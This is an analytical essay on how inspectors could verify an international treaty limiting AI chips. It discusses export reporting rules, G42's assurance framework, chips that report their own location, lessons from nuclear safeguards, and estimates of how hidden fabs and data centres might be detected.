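Some of the reports the rule requires could help build a registry of chips, although the rule was not designed for that. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Exporters that use this exception must report every month, listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list of required details includes almost everything a registry needs except serial numbers. Without those, an inspector who found 5,000 chips in Johor could not confirm that they were the same 5,000 an exporter had reported sending there.

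Malaysia may soon have its own figures on GPU imports and power use. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). American exporters would then be reporting shipments and Malaysian operators would be reporting arrivals. The two governments have not announced any plan to compare these records, but doing so would give them a small working version of the matching that a treaty would need.

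The American test would be hard to transfer directly to a treaty. It treats users differently by nationality, and VOA reports that China's foreign ministry has accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". It also depends on American technology, so it does not cover Huawei's chips. A treaty could keep the useful part, in which large data centres find out who ultimately owns their large customers, and apply it equally to American and Chinese customers.

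### G42 and voluntary assurance

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has promised to show the US government more than the export rules demand of most buyers. In February 2026 it announced an "assurance framework" for American chips in its data centres. The safeguards G42 lists include access controls, staff screening and continuous logging, and it intends to add cryptographic tracking of customers' computing use. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that the framework was a voluntary pilot that could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who has access, as Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*.

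"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because a company that hopes to buy more chips has a strong reason to volunteer. In November 2025 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, each to G42 and to Humain of Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) quotes the department's condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42's allocation is worth about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a hundred times the threshold in the new American rule.

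It is unclear how much of the system exists. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot in which G42 tracks every job on the cluster and American partners can check it in real time. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a more cautious State Department statement from April. By then G42's secure computing environment was in operation, but G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the shared display for American officials. These accounts come from the company, its government and the American government, which approved the sales, so they are weak evidence that the tracking would withstand deliberate deception.

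Even if the tracking works, it can show who ran which job on the connected chips, but not how many chips there are. If someone unplugs a chip and takes it away, it stops running jobs on the cluster, so the system would detect the loss only if it also checked that every serial number was still present. The information also goes only to the US government. China would hardly accept a treaty on those terms, though the same records could in principle go to a joint inspectorate.

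### Chips that report their own location

Some of this travelling and counting would be unnecessary if inspectors could ask each chip where it was. One design uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and returns it. If the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

$$D = \frac{c \times t}{2}$$

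where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 750 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the answer and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

This is good enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not Singapore from Johor, just across the strait, or Shenzhen from Hong Kong. Over such short distances, ordinary network delays are larger than the difference in travel time. Near a border, the reply may therefore not show which country the hardware is in. The reply also never identifies the owner or the remote user.

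In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see location checks as a cheap way for honest owners to show that they still have their chips. They think some mechanisms of this kind could run on existing chips after a software update, but they list resistance to tampering, potentially by a state, as an open problem. If an attacker extracts a chip's secret key, a small device in Singapore can answer the location checks correctly while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The attacker needs to extract each chip's key only once, and a government with a good laboratory might be able to do this for thousands of chips.

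Scher and colleagues are more sceptical about existing chips, because an owner who wants to avoid the check can decline the update. They think inspectors must first physically locate the chips. Baker and colleagues also see limits to security features in chips generally. These features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they still have unsolved technical problems, states may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips might have to be replaced. External devices may suit existing chips better, since inspectors could attach some of them to chips already in use, but these devices also need more development.

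Trust in the supplier is already a practical problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions, which Nvidia denied. O'Gara and colleagues discuss combining location checks with a lock that disables chips in forbidden places. Leaving the lock out of a treaty and letting both sides examine the design would be wiser, because neither government is likely to fill its data centres with chips that the other could switch off.

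Commercial interest may speed up the work. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in. Senators have since proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips to keep them out of unauthorised places, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Optional software like Nvidia's is useful against careless dealers, but not against a state that is trying to cheat, because the state can choose not to install it.

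For the next few years, location reports would be most useful for deciding which halls to visit. A chip that stops reporting may be broken, switched off or gone. If 2 percent of the 1.28 million H100-equivalents in the sampling example were not reporting on a given day, that would be 25,600, nearly a significant quantity under the looser limit. Inspectors could first visit the halls where the most chips had stopped reporting, then choose the remaining visits at random. They would need to read each chip's electronic identity as well as its label, because people have falsified serial-number labels.

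## Looking for undeclared plants and chips

A chip account covers only the plants and data centres that a state has declared. State A's account could balance exactly while an undeclared fab made thousands more chips. Inspectors therefore also have to search for undeclared sites, and they can be much less sure of the results of a search than of an audit.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements, which date from the early 1970s, focus on declared sites. Baker found that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under such agreements, and that the safeguards did not detect them. All four programmes came to light or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close enough that governments strengthened the system. Since the late 1990s states have been able to adopt an Additional Protocol, which obliges them to declare more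 and makes it politically much easier for inspectors to visit a suspect site. The older system kept failing in states without the protocol. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

Baker knows of no major failure in a state that had both agreements in force, though nobody can count the violations that stayed secret. He also knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under both, so the stronger system is almost untested. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three suspect sites they sampled. The stronger system is also slow. In its report for 2021, the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both agreements for undeclared material or activities.

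The legal lesson applies fairly well to chips. Inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites, and intelligence agencies need a way to pass them tips. Technical detection is harder to adapt, because uranium leaves particles that a cotton swab can pick up years later, while a data centre leaves no such trace once the servers are gone. Baker also points out that states have reasons to announce a finished bomb, since deterrence and prestige depend on others knowing about it. A state could benefit from a prohibited AI model without telling anyone, so it may be less likely to reveal one voluntarily.

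The incentive to cheat may also differ from that under nuclear treaties. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties relied on both sides accepting that they were equally vulnerable. An AI race could leave one side with a lasting monopoly, so the two sides may not have that reason for restraint. If so, the few known attempts to cheat on nuclear treaties are a poor guide to how many to expect under a chip agreement.

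### Signs of a hidden site

Inspectors would have several kinds of evidence to work with, and each has innocent explanations:

| Sign | What else could cause it | Available without the state's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines delivered or serviced | A plant that makes ordinary chips | Yes for foreign machines, if the maker and its government help; no for domestic ones |
| Purchases of gases, light-sensitive coatings and blank wafers | Declared fabs, display and solar factories | Imports only |
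| A large, steady power load | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines, ordinary data centres | Only through espionage; otherwise inspectors need the utility's records |
| Cooling equipment and new buildings in satellite images | Ordinary data centres, factories, hospitals | Yes |
| Specialists moving somewhere unexpected | Normal hiring, a declared project | Partly, from job advertisements, travel and former colleagues |
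| A whistleblower's report | A grudge, a rumour or a planted story | Sometimes, but the state can isolate or punish its staff |

Satellite images are relatively easy to collect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large data centres from news reports and satellite images, then estimate their size with the help of building permits and company disclosures. According to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, they count the cooling units and the fans on each unit, because cooling is a good clue to power consumption. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the sites found this way hold 15 percent of the world's AI computing power. However, Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, and most of their owners had no reason to hide them.

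Koopmanschap and Barten also worked out how quickly the visible signs fade as a data centre gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Other buildings with the same equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger ones |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
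| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 43 percent of American commercial buildings |

One estimate is that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tries to hide them. It relies on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But newer chips make sites easier to hide. A B200 does about twice the work of an H100 for well under twice the power, so 10,000 H100-equivalents of B200s could draw less than 10 megawatts.

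Wasil and colleagues note that a state can hide a data centre by putting it underground and pumping the heat into a river or lake. They consider infrared images promising, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is hard to mask. Baker and colleagues are less hopeful about detecting sites that are underwater or otherwise well hidden and whose staff keep quiet.

A utility would notice a customer that drew 10 megawatts day and night, but might not find it odd. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which probably misses many in China, and an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Aluminium smelters also run around the clock and could be good places to hide a data centre. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that China could convert multi-gigawatt substations from aluminium mills to data centres in less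 than six months. A converted smelter's power records might hardly change, so inspectors would have to check that it was still producing aluminium.

A hidden fab would have to keep buying blank wafers, gases and coatings. Baker suggests watching suppliers' sales for purchases that no declared plant explains, but the quantities could be too small to notice. The world's 12-inch fabs can process more than 9 million wafers a month, so a secret fab that started 22,000 a month would use about a quarter of one percent of the supply. China also makes some of its own blank wafers. Sales of the most advanced coatings would be a better clue because Japanese companies make most of them. However, a declared fab could order more than it needs and pass the rest to the hidden one.

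People who work at a secret site can reveal more than satellite images, but they may speak up late. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, and that former ASML engineers had worked on it under false names. Insiders talked only after the machine existed. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A government running a secret programme can stop its staff from contacting an inspectorate, so Wasil and colleagues also propose regular in-person interviews. These require the state's consent and reach only the employees that inspectors know about.

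### Why a fab is harder to hide than a store of chips

An advanced fab takes two years or more to build. It needs a huge cleanroom, purified water, thousands of workers, hundreds of machines from suppliers in several countries, and spare parts for as long as it runs. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can currently build a covert fab for leading AI chips because it would be too large and complex.

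By contrast, 10,000 H100s fit into 1,250 servers that together weigh about 160 tonnes, less than one of ASML's largest EUV machines, which weighs 180 tonnes according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*. The servers could sit in a warehouse for years without drawing power, and a lorry could move a few dozen of them at a time.

Outsiders may be unable to settle a dispute over even a machine of that size. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, June 2026) reported that ASML had denied ever shipping an EUV machine or its specially designed parts to China, after a report that American officials feared one had arrived there. The officials declined to provide documents and did not claim to have proof of a machine operating in China, according to TechSpot. ASML has a strong argument, since it makes few of these machines and its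 own staff have to maintain them. But outsiders had only statements from the company and the officials to go on. ASML has sold a few hundred EUV machines, so a treaty inspectorate could have settled the question by visiting every one.

A state that wanted extra chips would probably put undeclared machines into a declared fab or use a known plant for an undeclared purpose, since either would be easier than building a secret fab. Satellite images would show only a chip plant where the state had declared one. To find this kind of cheating, inspectors need to know how many machines a state has and how much those machines could make.

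### What missing scanners could make

A lithography machine of the kind used for advanced chips is also called a scanner. If $n$ scanners each expose $r$ wafers an hour for $h$ hours a year, and every wafer needs $e$ exposures, the scanners can process at most

$$W = \frac{n \times r \times h}{e}$$

wafers a year. Suppose inspectors compare suppliers' sales with the machines in declared plants and cannot account for ten scanners. At 200 exposures an hour, 8,000 hours a year and 60 exposures per wafer,

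$$W = \frac{10 \times 200 \times 8{,}000}{60} \approx 267{,}000$$

which is about 22,000 wafers a month. With the yields assumed earlier for Huawei's Ascend 910C, those wafers would hold enough logic for about 1.2 million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than twice a cap of 500,000, and a single missing scanner would account for about 120,000.

The real figure would probably be lower. Eight thousand hours is 91 percent of the year, and a secret plant without the maker's engineers might manage far less. The plant would also have to repeat some exposures and use others for test wafers. It would need enough etching and deposition machines to keep up with the scanners, and poor yields or a shortage of memory could further reduce the number of finished chips. Some of the missing scanners might be broken, in storage or in use for car chips.

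The result is an upper limit only if the inspectorate uses the lowest plausible number of exposures for $e$. Not every layer needs an advanced scanner, and if older machines handled half of the 60 exposures, the same ten scanners could process 44,000 wafers a month.

There is some evidence that wafer output can be estimated reasonably well from the number of lithography machines. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies this method to EUV machines, assuming that each machine handles 160 wafers an hour and runs 84 percent of the time, and that each wafer needs 20 exposures. The result is about 60,000 wafers a year per machine, or about 2 million for all of them. A separate estimate, based on reports of TSMC's and Samsung's production, came to 2.16 million. However, those reports were partly rumours, and the method should work best in cases like this one, where nearly all the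 machines make the same class of chip.

### Testing the limit on China

China makes its AI dies on immersion scanners, an older type of lithography machine that sharpens the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Chinese fabs expose the most demanding layers two to four times to get the fine detail that an EUV machine can print in one pass. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2024, and that China has several hundred in total.

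Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that China's 2024 purchases alone could let it start several million wafers of the 7-nanometre class. They assume that each scanner can make at most 2.4 million exposures a year, which means processing 275 wafers an hour without a pause. Under the more modest assumptions in the ten-scanner example, 90 scanners could still process 200,000 wafers a month, over four times the 45,000 that Patel and colleagues estimated for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. With 300 scanners, the total would be 667,000 a month, about fifteen times SMIC's estimated capacity.

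These results are too high to be much use for estimating how many AI chips China makes. Most of the country's immersion scanners print memory, camera sensors and older kinds of logic, and Fedasiuk and Torres were arguing for tighter export controls, so they had no reason to emphasise the other bottlenecks. Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million logic dies for 2026 would need only four or five scanners at the yields assumed earlier. For China, the calculation works better for a short list of missing machines, or for one site, than for the country as a whole. It also shows that China could multiply its output of AI dies without importing another scanner if it had enough of the other machines and cut production of other chips enough.

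Servicing helps outsiders keep track of the fleet. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites an expert who says ASML has to maintain its scanners about every six months, and argues that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without this maintenance. ASML's engineers should therefore know where most of the machines are. CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute both want to end the servicing to slow China down, but ending it would also deprive a future inspectorate of its best outside source of information about the fleet.

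ASML's knowledge is already becoming less complete. Chinese fabs have been upgrading older scanners with reverse-engineered and grey-market parts, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. ASML's records may therefore understate what a machine can do, and they would not include Chinese-made machines. SMIC is testing an immersion scanner from the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng, and China's EUV prototype reportedly won't be commercially useful before 2030. CNAS warns that Beijing has exaggerated such breakthroughs before. If Chinese scanners reach volume production, inspectors will have to monitor the plants that build them, as they would a fab.

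Counting scanners by site can mislead when fabs are connected. An automated track, or wafer bridge, links two of SMIC's fabs. According to Patel and colleagues, one fab was on the American list of restricted companies and made advanced logic, while the other could import machines freely because it claimed to run only older processes. Outsiders do not know what crosses the bridge, but it lets the two buildings work as one fab.

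Suppose the advanced building has five scanners and its neighbour has ten. If the advanced building does all 60 exposures itself, it can process about 11,000 wafers a month. If it does only the 20 most demanding and sends the wafers next door for the other 40, it can process about 33,000. An inspectorate that assessed only the legal site would understate the possible output by two thirds, even if it had counted every scanner in both buildings correctly.

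Chipmaking machines can be moved, as wafers can. Patel and colleagues point out that a supplier can deliver a machine to a warehouse and the buyer can later install it in any fab. They estimate that the fabs Huawei controls spent $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than all but three companies in the world. That spending was visible from outside even though many of the fabs used other names. A purchase of ten immersion scanners would have been much harder to spot. At the prices Fedasiuk and Torres give, the scanners would cost roughly $550 million to $780 million, about 2 percent of what Chinese companies spent with the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024.

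### Would inspectors find a hidden site in time?

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that if the parties locate and track a very large share of existing chips at the start, an evader will have few left to hide. To keep every site in a secret network below the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored chips, an evader would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it. This argument is convincing if the evader is a company or a criminal group, but weaker if it is a government, which could ignore the limit and put all its hidden chips in one guarded building.

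Intelligence agencies may also find sites that researchers cannot. In February 2026 a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned Blackwell chips, which were probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew, so outsiders cannot check the claim. If the claim is true, the United States found the chips without China's consent, but announced this only after the training was over.

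The pessimistic case is that quite large sites could stay hidden for long enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal but do not think anyone could rule one out. They also estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would remain unaccounted for even after a thorough search for their owners, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. It is not a firm limit, because a government could also seize chips from a known owner. The last column shows how long each quantity would need for a run of $10^{26}$ operations at 40 percent of peak speed, if all the chips could work together:

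| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Time for $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest site that satellites mostly find (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 10,000 | 290 days |
| Large site that nobody could rule out (Koopmanschap and Barten) | 100,000 | 29 days |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 4 days |
| Chips with no traceable owner (Koopmanschap and Barten) | about 1,000,000 | 3 days |

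The smuggling estimate is the best evidence that a large unrecorded stock can build up. Epoch AI's central estimate is that more than half of the smuggled chips left no public trace. But those chips are scattered among many buyers, and the Chinese government was not obliged to look for them. A treaty would oblige it to look for undeclared chips, although the government might itself be hiding them.

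Inspectors are more likely to find a secret site the longer they have to look. If they had a 60 percent chance each year of finding any given site, a fab that takes three years to build and start up would have only a 6 percent chance of reaching production unnoticed, since $0.4^3 = 0.064$. A hidden cluster that needs one month for its training run would have a 93 percent chance of finishing. The 60 percent figure is invented, and it is generous for a cluster, because a data centre gives off fewer signs than a fab. Inspectors who wait for a hidden cluster to start running will therefore usually be too late. They have a better chance earlier, when the state builds the site or fails to declare the chips in the opening inventory.
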